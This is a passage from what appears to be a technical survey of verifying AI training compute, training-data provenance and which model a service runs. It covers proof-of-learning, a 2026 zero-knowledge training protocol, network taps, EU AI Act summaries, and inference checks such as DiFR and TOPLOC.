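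The two sides would then take the transcript to a small, isolated cluster that both trust. There the verifier would repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the record. If enough randomly chosen segments matched, a program in the cluster could check the run's total compute or its settings and report only whether they complied with the rules.

To stop a developer from passing off one long run as several short ones, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short published seed. He also suggests that developers commit to the settings and data order before training, so that they cannot choose data to fit a snapshot they have already seen.

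Inspectors would need to visit only a sample of the chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a prohibited run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a month of its end. A run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, would require 24,300 inspections a year for the same chance, because it uses far fewer chips.

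These figures assume that all the chips log accurately. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the logging. Inspectors would therefore also look for signs of tampering. Firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt, and finding training runs on those chips is a separate problem.

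### How proof-of-learning fared

Shavit's idea of repeating training segments comes from proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help developers show that they had trained a model they claimed to own. The verifier repeats the training between selected pairs of checkpoints and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

The verifier has to allow some difference because GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order their parallel computations finish, and the order affects the rounding. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

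Other researchers soon produced false transcripts that passed the proof-of-learning check. Proof-of-learning was also designed to stop a thief who had only the finished weights and the unordered data, whereas a developer trying to hide a violation has the real transcript to work from and might spend more on a forgery than the original training cost. Shavit left the search for a secure protocol to future work.

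Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud reported in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that their methods caught every known attack from the proof-of-learning literature, partly by testing whether the model had seen particular data. This was good progress, but it gives little evidence of how the methods would handle attacks not yet invented. Two years later, Baker and colleagues wrote that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial repeat of the training run was still an open problem.

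### The June 2026 design

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose making training exactly repeatable, so that the verifier no longer has to accept near matches. The developer would then answer random checks with zero-knowledge proofs, without showing anyone its weights or code.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that also proved randomly chosen parts of a training run. The new design would prove the chips' floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding, instead of a fixed-point version of it. It would also compare the developer's record with a separate record of the traffic between its servers.

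Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of one training step. The specification lists every operation, including the order in which the chips add numbers, but the verifier sees only its hash. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.

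During training, the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so repeating a step gives exactly the same bits. At every step they also hash six tables of intermediate values in each layer. For 2,048 tokens, Llama's 126 layers produce about 35 gigabytes of these tables. The hashes form Merkle trees, and the developer publishes the trees' top values in a chain. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the previous one, so the developer can't alter an early entry without changing all the later ones.

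Since the developer could have invented all these hashes, the verifier also installs network taps on the cables between servers. The taps hash the traffic, and because training is exactly repeatable, an honest repeat of a step should produce the same traffic. A developer could instead use network cards with attested firmware, which would be easier to install but offer weaker protection against someone who can tamper with the firmware or the supply chain.

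The verifier's challenge is a random number that determines which steps, layers and table entries the developer has to prove. The verifier commits to this number before training starts but keeps it secret until the developer's chain of hashes is final, so that the developer can't cheat only on the parts it won't have to prove. The commitment prevents the verifier from changing the number later to target parts of the model it wants to learn about.

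To answer, the developer loads the weights it saved for the chosen step and repeats the calculation. It then proves that the selected entries match the published hashes and follow from the specified operations. If a value travelled between servers, it must also match the tap's record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest checking 4,605 entries in each sampled table. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10<sup>−20</sup>.

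The developer can also commit in advance to a limit on the run's total FLOP. The proof of each step then adds that step's operations to a running total and confirms that the total is still below the limit. A developer could make other promises in the same way, for example that the run includes no reinforcement learning.

There are several ways to understate a run's compute, and each would leave a different trace:

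| What the developer hides | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Larger layers | The committed weight tables have the wrong dimensions |
| More layers | The last declared layer does not lead to the recorded output, and the servers exchange too much data |
| More training data | Some steps use examples that are not in the committed dataset |
| More steps | The taps record more rounds of traffic than the developer declared |

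Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a check aimed only at these four would cost $15,000 to $25,000. A stricter check of the whole procedure might require proving 500 to 1,000 complete steps, which would cost $7 million to $14 million.

### What random checks catch

The sampling formula for recomputation also applies here. If a fraction *f* of the steps are false, *n* random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, the developer has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks. The chance falls to 1 per cent with 459 checks and to about 4 in 100,000 with 1,000. These figures assume that a check always recognises a false step when it samples one.

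A developer that wants to understate its compute substantially usually has to falsify much more than 1 per cent of the run. If it commits to only enough data for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but trains for 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 74 per cent of the steps use undeclared data. Four random checks would miss this only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

A developer could make cheating harder to detect by limiting the false part of the record to a single step. It could pause the declared run, train the model off the record for a month, and then continue from the improved weights. The only false entry would be the step where the weights changed. In a run of 100,000 steps, 300 random checks would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding that step. The taps would reveal the extra training if it took place on the same servers, but not if the developer used a cluster that the verifier didn't know about.

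The developer could also do the extra training first and declare the result as its initial weights. Shavit's rule about random initial weights would prevent this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a similar check, but they say it still needs precise public rules for generating the weights, and they don't include it in the basic design.

Honest developers can fail a check too, because chips occasionally produce a wrong bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run the size of Llama's. If each error affected a different step in a run of 100,000 steps, checking 300 complete steps would have a 26 to 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected step. The verifier therefore can't treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating. A developer could also disguise small changes as hardware errors, and nobody has a reliable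 test for telling the two apart.

### Estimated costs and measured costs

For a run like Llama's, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's overhead would be about 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Making the run exactly repeatable accounts for 1.6 to 8.2 percentage points of this, and hashing for most of the rest. They think a proof of concept that developers could deploy would take about three years, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

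They contrast this with a figure from Baker and colleagues, who reported that proving training in zero knowledge would multiply the compute required by about 500,000. At that rate, a 67-day run would take roughly 92,000 years to prove on the same hardware. But that figure covers proving the entire run, while the 2 to 10 per cent is mainly the overhead of keeping records that the verifier can sample later.

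Individual proofs would still take an enormous amount of compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours, even if only a sample of the entries were checked. That estimate is for a batch of 2,048 tokens, which a single H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed could process in about 12 seconds. The proof would therefore take about 2 million times as much GPU time as the training it checks. The design is affordable because the verifier would request very few of these proofs. The example budget covers proofs of ten full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks, for a total of $326,000.

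The estimate for a full step also looks optimistic because of the batch size. The budget assumes 100,000 steps, so training on 15.6 trillion tokens would mean processing about 156 million per step. A proof that covers only 2,048 tokens leaves out nearly all of the step. The verifier would also have to sample within the batch, or the proof would require considerably more computation.

Storage could also be a problem. One copy of Llama's weights takes 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a large data centre. But if 100,000 steps take 67 days, 100 steps last only about an hour and a half. The verifier would have to issue its challenges and the developer answer them before the old weights were deleted. Keeping the weights from every step would take about 81,000 terabytes. The developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints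 and repeat the training from there, as long as it saved everything else needed for an exact repeat.

Almost all these figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much exact repeatability slows training, but only for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s. Each step took 1.6 per cent longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent longer with texts of 8,192, so the slowdown could be greater with longer texts. Large runs also often split single layers across the GPUs in a server, which must then exchange data. Existing methods for making that exchange repeatable lose 64 to 89 per cent of its bandwidth, and the custom software that might avoid this loss is only a proposal.

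The biggest uncertainty is whether the proof can be produced. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a transformer with only a million weights. If that turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also have no settled way to match the bytes on a network cable to the values in the developer's tables, and without one the taps' records would be of little use in a challenge.

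### Repeating steps instead of proving them

A simpler system already works on small models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that makes a signed record of every training step and repeats about 1 per cent of the steps on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma built it mainly so that researchers could trust each other's results, and they tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights.

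Liu and Sharma consider proof-of-learning impractical at scale because copying all the weights at every step would be slow. Their software instead takes a small fingerprint of the weights by multiplying them by fixed matrices to get a much smaller set of numbers and hashing the result. It also hashes the batch of data and the running averages that the update rule uses. It records the state before and after the step, and only then draws a random number to decide whether to repeat that step.

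Liu and Sharma also attacked their own system by trying to change a 100-million-weight model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint. The fingerprint revealed every attempt they reported. For a 2-billion-weight model on two GPUs, the system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. This overhead is higher than Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues predict for their design, but Liu and Sharma measured theirs on a complete working system.

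The weak point is that the developer runs the checks on its own machine. The part of the software that signs the record is hidden there in deliberately scrambled code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy that code or change how it behaves. The scrambling may be enough to discourage a researcher from exaggerating a result, but a state's intelligence agency could put far more effort into breaking it.

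Rival states would probably want to repeat the steps somewhere that neither controls alone. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes this the main plan. Network taps produce commitments to the evidence, and the two sides later check random samples in rooms with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are the second choice, if they mature. In a related proposal, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the verifier receives only signed hashes, and the developer keeps the underlying data until the verifier selects part of it to check.

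*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record the data entering the cluster and the results leaving it, but not what the servers inside send each other. Repeating the training work in a closed room avoids the unsolved problem of proving the backward pass, but the developer has to bring its secrets into the room.

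### Training that the 2026 design does not cover

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their protocol for pre-training a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its roughly one trillion. The FLOP estimate has to count only the 32 billion, since counting the full trillion would overstate the total about thirtyfold. The model also routes tokens to different experts during training, so the traffic between servers depends on the data. The developer would have to commit to the routing choices at every step and prove that they followed the declared rule.

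Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates the answers it learns from, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance, as Shavit noted in 2023. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to the random seeds and the scoring rule instead, which would let the verifier check whether the model produced the recorded answers. If a second model does the scoring, that model's training needs its own record. The researchers recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where a fixed program can score the answers. Compute is also harder to count, because the formula with the factor of 6 leaves out the compute used to generate answers.

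When a run is spread over several data centres, the verifier needs taps on all the connections, which different companies or governments may control. It then has to combine records from sites whose clocks differ slightly and whose operators may not all be honest.

Even within one data centre, the taps record only the traffic between servers, not what the GPUs inside a server send each other over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that protected software on the GPUs could hash this traffic, but current confidential-computing features lack the interface and the speed to do it. Using this software would also require the verifier to trust the GPU manufacturer, which the taps were partly meant to avoid.

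## Checking where training data came from

A developer can prove that it followed its declared training procedure without showing what the data contained. A novelist may want to know whether a model learned from her book, and the developer may want to answer without publishing its dataset. The developer could make any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What it leaves open |
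|---|---|---|
| This item was in the data | A membership proof | Whether the model learned from the committed data |
| This item was not in the data | A non-membership proof | Altered copies of the item |
| Every item passed a filter | A proof that applies the filter to every committed item | Mistakes in the filter itself |
| The data came from a lawful or consenting source | A statement signed by the source | Whether the signer held the rights |

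### Proving that an item is in the dataset, or that it isn't

A membership proof is an ordinary path through a Merkle tree and takes up only about a kilobyte, even for a dataset of ten billion documents. Few developers would volunteer proof that their dataset contains a pirated novel, but they might offer a membership proof to a publisher that is owed a fee for each article used, or to a regulator that wants to see certain safety examples in the data.

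To prove that an item is absent, the developer sorts the documents by their hashes before building the tree. Suppose the sorted hashes are 12, 27, 58 and 91, and the novel's hash is 41. The developer shows the verifier 27 and 58 with their paths. The left and right turns in the paths show that these two hashes are next to each other, so 41 can't be between them. A dishonest developer could still have put 41 after 91, so the developer also has to prove, once for the whole tree, that each hash is larger than the one before.

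This answer reveals two neighbouring hashes, which the verifier could test against guesses. Adding the usual secret random number before hashing would prevent that, but then the verifier couldn't work out where the novel belongs in the order. The developer can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to hide the neighbouring hashes.

### One changed character

With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one letter moves the text to an unrelated place in the sorted tree. If the dataset contains a copy of the novel with one comma missing, the developer can truthfully prove that the novelist's file is not in the dataset.

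Even if the developer isn't trying to cheat, the stored text will rarely match the author's file exactly, because ordinary cleaning strips out page numbers and splits books into pieces.

The claim therefore has to specify a similarity test, such as "no document shares more than 10 per cent of its 13-word sequences with this novel". Changing one word in a copied 1,000-word passage affects at most 13 of its 988 sequences, so at least 975 still match. A translation would share almost none, so the test would miss it. A test that compared meanings could catch the translation, but it might also flag reviews and plot summaries. The two sides have to agree on a test and a threshold before they know the result.

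A sorted tree can't rule out near copies of the novel, because their hashes could be anywhere in it. To rule them out, the developer has to compare the novel with every document and show that each one passed this filter.

### ZkAudit and the cost of checking everything

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) introduces ZkAudit, a system that can prove such a claim. The developer first commits to its data and final weights, and proves in zero knowledge that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then propose any function of the data and weights, and the developer publishes the result with a second zero-knowledge proof that it was computed correctly. ZkAudit does reveal the model's architecture.

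In the copyright test, the function extracted visual features from each of 1,020 flower photographs and checked that they differed from the features of a copyright holder's picture. The test cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. That price seems to exclude the proof of training, since the cheapest proof that stayed within 1 per cent of normal accuracy cost $282.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used small image classifiers and a film recommender, and they call their audits proofs of concept. Their image tests started from models that were already trained, so an audit of the 1,020 flower photographs can't rule out that the starting model had learned from the copyright holder's picture. The same gap exists when a developer fine-tunes somebody else's model, and it is usually much larger because most of the data went into the earlier training.

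At 10 cents an item, filtering ten billion documents would cost about a billion dollars. Comparing word sequences should be much cheaper than running an image network, but the developer would still have to include every document in the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking a random sample with a public classifier instead. If none of 10,000 sampled documents failed, the verifier could be 99 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.05 per cent of the full set would fail. In a set of ten billion, that still leaves room for 4.6 million documents. (The general statistical bound they suggest is looser, and would allow about 1.5 per cent.)

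Sampling can support a claim that a dataset contains little hateful text. It is almost useless to a novelist who wants to know whether the dataset includes her book, because a random sample of one in every million documents would almost certainly miss any particular one.

The developer could also run the filter on the whole dataset inside attested hardware. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where the verifier will trust only cryptography, and trusted hardware or sampling for large, continuous workloads. Filtering a pre-training dataset looks much more like the second case. With any of these methods, the verifier learns only that the filter passed each document. If the filter misses one pirated book in fifty, those books can remain in the dataset even when the proof is valid.

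### Testing whether the dataset produced the model

These checks are of little use if the developer commits to a clean dataset and trains on another one. ZkAudit addresses this by proving that the model was trained on the committed dataset, but the proof takes far too much computation for a large language model. Some researchers have instead looked for traces of the data in the model.

A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen, and Choi and colleagues used this to measure memorisation. For each text, they subtracted the model's loss on that text from its average loss on held-out texts. If the average is 3.2 and its loss on the text is 3.0, the difference of 0.2 is a rough measure of memorisation. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each portion of the data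 was highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model had trained on it, and then faded. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with up to a billion weights and was clearer in the larger ones.

A verifier can use this to estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Suppose 10 per cent of held-out texts fall below some memorisation score. If the developer had skipped half of a portion of the declared data, at least about 5 per cent of that portion should fall below the same score. If only 0.5 per cent does, the developer skipped at most about 5 per cent of the portion. Choi and colleagues got tight estimates from 1 per cent of the data, and their new tests added 1.3 per cent to the compute used in training.

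Undeclared additions are much harder to find, since the verifier can't test the model on texts it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added extra data to one portion of the run, either 50 per cent more of the same kind of text or 5 per cent of computer code. The memorisation test didn't detect the additions, but the weights changed by a suspicious amount at that point, and repeating the portion gave a different result. Both of these checks would miss a modest amount of extra data confined to a few portions. Choi and colleagues conclude that their method can't yet detect copyright violations, the novelist's only concern. The method also requires the verifier to see the data and the weights.

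Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a test to help developers recognise unauthorised copies of their models without access to the weights. Models memorise later training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so the test measures whether a suspect model assigns higher probability to examples from later in the original run. If the original developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern except by chance.

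The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of seeing so strong a pattern by chance was about one in 100 million or less. In those cases, the trace of the original order of the training data had survived further training on other data.

A verifier could use the same test to check that a declared dataset was used to train a model, as long as the developer fixed the order of its documents before training. Otherwise, the developer could take any finished model, sort a clean dataset by how well the model predicts each document, and declare that order, which would produce a perfect correlation. Even if the developer doesn't cheat, passing the test shows only that the declared data affected the model. The model may also have learned from other data.

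The novelist also cannot establish whether the model was trained on her book by testing it on that book alone. Liang and colleagues note that their system can prove a committed model's loss on a single text, and that a low loss is the usual sign of memorisation. But a famous passage may appear in thousands of reviews and essays, so the model could have a low loss on it without having been trained on the book. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that such tests cannot reliably confirm or refute the use of a particular record.

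### What a signature adds to a commitment

A pirated copy of a novel can be identical to a licensed copy and so have the same hash. The developer can commit to the file, label it "licensed" and prove facts about its content, but none of those proofs would show where the file came from.

Akgül and colleagues describe a system that ties fine-tuning to a committed list of sources, licences and cleaning steps, and can enforce quotas on the data used in each pass through the dataset. They report that proving one training step on 2,048 tokens takes 17 to 31 seconds, which is faster than the VeriLoRA figures, though the tests may not be comparable. They call verified training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*", but the proof can show only that every item the developer used was labelled as licensed. If the developer wrote the labels, the verifier still has to trust that they are accurate.

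A publisher could sign a provenance record containing a file's hash, the date and the permitted uses, so that evidence of the file's origin does not come from the developer alone. The developer could then prove in zero knowledge that every item has a valid signature from a publisher on an approved list, without revealing which publisher supplied what. If the developer cleans the text, its hash changes and the signature no longer matches, so the proof must also show that an agreed cleaning program turned the signed file into the stored one.

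A signature shows that the holder of a certain key made a statement about the data, but the statement could be wrong or out of date. A publisher might have been mistaken about owning the digital rights, or an author might have since withdrawn her consent. Use without permission may still be lawful under copyright exceptions, but these differ between countries, and a court may have to decide. Most web pages have no signed record, so for now signatures are best suited to data that a developer licenses directly, such as a news archive or a hospital's records.

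*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system for the hospital case. An authority, assumed to be honest, signs a dataset's top hash and a description of the data. The provider fine-tunes a model on the data and attaches a proof to each answer. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the proof took 1.45 seconds to produce on a laptop and 1.06 seconds to check.

The proof is so fast because it covers only the validity of the signature and two calculations, not the training itself. The provider must correctly subtract the old weights from the new ones, then correctly combine the difference with numbers derived from the signed description. Judging from the published equations, any change to the weights would pass these checks, so a provider that had received the signed dataset could fine-tune on something else and still pass. The timings also need confirmation, because the paper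 lists the same three pairs of times for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets.

### Synthetic data and other models' outputs

Suppose a developer asks an existing model to retell the novel chapter by chapter and then trains a new model on the retellings. The novel is not in the new dataset, and a test for shared word sequences would probably find nothing. The developer can truthfully state in a signed record that it generated the text itself. The dataset passes every check, yet the new model has learned the book's plot and characters.

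Repairing the chain would require a record, for each synthetic item, of the model that generated it, the prompt, and any documents in the prompt. The verifier would then need the same evidence about that model's training data, and about any model that generated part of it. The chain ends at any model whose developer provides no records. Developers also unknowingly collect machine-generated text from the web, and nobody signed that text when it was made.

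Kuditipudi and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the owner of the first model. They repeated the last part of their own model's training on reshuffled data, compared the versions, and could recognise text the model had generated from a few hundred tokens. A method without retraining used less compute but needed several hundred thousand tokens. But the owner would have to see the text, and a developer with a private dataset would have to run the test somewhere that kept the data hidden.

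### What EU law makes providers publish

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released earlier. They also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honoring rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining.

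The European Commission's template for the summary asks for the main public datasets, whether the provider used licensed or user data, and which models generated any synthetic data. For material the provider collected from the web, it asks for the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. The provider reports the size of the dataset only in broad ranges.

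If the summary names a collection known to contain pirated books, the novelist has good reason to suspect that hers was among them. If it doesn't, she learns little, because a small website with the full text of her book could easily fall outside the top 10 per cent. The summary describes filtering in words and doesn't have to include a commitment, a signature from a source or a proof. According to the Act's introductory text, the EU's AI Office should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work.

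The summary covers some things that the cryptographic tools handle badly, such as synthetic data. Providers have to answer a question about it and can be fined for a false answer, while a Merkle tree is equally valid whether people or models wrote the documents in it. Providers could combine the two by publishing the top hash of the dataset's tree alongside the summary. The novelist could then ask for a similarity check against that dataset, and the developer couldn't swap in a cleaner one before answering.

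## Checking which model is running

A developer's proofs about its training data apply to one set of weights, so they don't help a customer whose requests go to a different set. To rule this out, the service provider also has to support the claim that its outputs came from the weights behind the commitment.

### Weights and product names

In hosted services, model names are claims without any cryptographic backing, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out. A provider could save money by running a smaller or more coarsely rounded model under the same name. Song lists other ways to do this, such as shortening the reasoning budget or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. The provider could also shorten the system prompt, the standing instructions that it adds to each conversation. Even an honest provider may route easy questions to a small model.

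A hash of the weights changes when the weights are rounded but not when the system prompt changes. Karvonen and colleagues therefore check outputs against a full specification, which covers the weights, number format, sampling settings and random seed. A product that switches between three models would need a commitment for each model and another for the routing rule.

Some sellers swap in a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that substitution was widespread. One service sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. Other mismatches are accidental. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts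 contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Why the same model gives different numbers

A verifier can run the committed weights on the same prompt and compare the replies, but they may differ even if the service is using the same model. As in training, the order of the additions affects the rounding, and in a busy service that order depends on how many requests the GPU is handling at once. The order also varies with the type of GPU, the software and the number of GPUs that share the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can even affect which experts process a token.

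The effect on the text can be large. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same software ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different replies.

*EigenAI* (2026) fixes the order of the additions, as the June 2026 design does for training, so a verifier only has to check whether two results are equal. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang have recently adopted deterministic inference too. Exact agreement still requires both sides to use the same software and type of chip, so a verifier with different equipment has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

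### Setting a tolerance

A threshold is easy to choose when the verifier can see all of a model's scores. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides three test tokens at random places in an encrypted prompt. The provider computes on the prompt without being able to read it, and the user compares the scores at those places with a precomputed list. Running the same model with different batch sizes changed the scores by at most 10.9 in total, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. The paper suggests a threshold of 15 to 20. However, its runs of the unchanged model varied only the batch size, and the method needs public weights and a slow form of encrypted computing.

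If the verifier has only the returned text, the scores of honest and altered replies overlap much more. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations against honest providers but causes the verifier to miss more substitutions. Karvonen and colleagues collect scores from honest runs on trusted machines, then set the threshold so that, for example, only 1 per cent of honest batches exceed it. Accepting more kinds of hardware as honest widens the range of normal scores, so more small alterations fall within it.

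### How DiFR works

DiFR ("divergence from reference") is Karvonen and colleagues' method of recomputation that tolerates numerical noise. It relies on a procedure many services use to choose tokens, in which the software adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called temperature determines how large the random numbers are. The software generates these numbers from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them.

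Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.50 for "Paris", 5.48 for "London" and 3.10 for "Rome". If the provider returned "London", the gap from the top total is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain, whereas the gap for "Rome" would be 2.40, which is much harder to explain. The verifier caps extreme gaps and averages the rest over many tokens. Most gaps are zero because provider and verifier choose the same token more than 98 per cent of the time.

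The verifier processes the finished reply in a single pass (prefill), which is usually several times faster than generating it again. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation for such a pass at about 1 per cent of the original. The saving probably depends on how efficiently the provider generates text.

### What DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts. They imitated honest providers by varying the GPUs and how the model was split between them, then made one deliberate change at a time. The table gives results for the 30-billion-weight model, which was the hardest to check. A value of 1 means the test separated altered batches from honest ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance. The figures cover only thresholds that flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches.

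| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored values for earlier tokens rounded to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline result is a value above 0.999 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, but that figure includes thresholds that produce many false alarms. Under the 1 per cent limit on false alarms, the value is 0.977. DiFR never detected the temperature change in this test, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the provider.

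Deciding which runs count as honest is partly a matter of judgement. One unaltered run of the 30-billion-weight model used a different serving program from Hugging Face. Leaving out tokens that the verifier's settings ruled out altogether, its average gap was 0.06, slightly larger than the 0.05 for the 4-bit version. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this run from their main honest group because including it would have hidden real alterations. A verifier that did the same would flag any honest provider that used the Hugging Face program.

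DiFR also needs the weights, so only the developer can run it on a closed model, unless the verifier gets access to the weights in a secure facility. The provider has to disclose the seed and its method of choosing tokens as well. Sampling at temperature zero uses no random numbers, so anyone with the weights can check a service today by sending requests at that setting, but a dishonest provider could use the right model only for those requests. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested DiFR with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

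### Fingerprints of activations

The verifier needs far fewer tokens if the provider also sends a compressed record of its activations, the intermediate values inside the network. *TOPLOC* (2025) encodes the largest values from the model's final hidden layer in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks whether its own values are close enough to the recorded ones. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check text that other people's computers generated for reinforcement learning. The verifiers could check the text up to 100 times as fast as those computers generated it.

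*TOPLOC* reports that its method caught every change to the model, prompt or number format in its tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues object that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as rounded weights. When they set thresholds separately, the same fingerprints detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens, so the threshold seems to be at fault. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, shrinks the activations by multiplying them by a shared random matrix. It reached 0.985 on the strict measure for 4-bit weights after only two tokens, and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

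A matching fingerprint shows that the real model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could write a reply with a small model and then run it once through the large model to get valid fingerprints. This would probably save money, judging by the speed figures Karvonen and colleagues report, although they argue that it would save nothing because the provider still has to run the large model. If the large model processes finished text four times as fast as it generates it, and the small model costs a tenth as much to run, the fraud would cost about 35 per cent as much as honest service. Also checking the chosen tokens with DiFR would expose the fraud.

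### Proving part of the calculation

A verifier without the weights can ask the provider to prove a few randomly chosen parts of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to all the activations with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks one value in the output and recalculates it from the values and weights that feed into it. It then picks one of those values at random and does the same, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. The checks have to continue to the input because two models may differ very little in their early layers, and because the input is the only part a cheating provider can't alter.

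For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit and the verifier took 12.44 milliseconds to check. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof on the same computer. The sampled proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's, and it isn't zero-knowledge because it reveals the weights and activations along the path.

The guarantee is also weaker. Anchuri and colleagues show that the check can tell the chat version of Llama 2 from its base version, and the three kinds of forgery they tried all failed. But if someone alters just one of the 4,096 values in a layer, a single path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change. The verifier would need more than 12,000 independent paths for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The method suits customers who suspect a provider of using a cheaper model. It gives much less protection against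 someone who forges one particular answer, a problem that Anchuri and colleagues leave open for language models.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) keeps the weights secret by giving each layer its own zero-knowledge proof. All the proofs refer to the same public commitment to the weights, and a chain of hashes links each layer's output to the next layer's input. An auditor who checks every layer gets the full guarantee. An auditor who checks 3 of 12 layers at random has a 25 per cent chance of finding a single false layer. If one layer is false in each of ten requests, the chance of finding at least one rises to 94 per cent. The provider has to commit to the whole calculation before it learns which layers the auditor has chosen.

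The proofs are small, at about 83 kilobytes for 12 layers, but slow to produce. The largest complete layer Wang measured was a sixth as wide as one in GPT-2, and proving it took 94 seconds without a GPU. All of GPT-2 is projected to take about two minutes on 12 GPUs. Wang intends the system for audits and high-stakes decisions, not live conversation.

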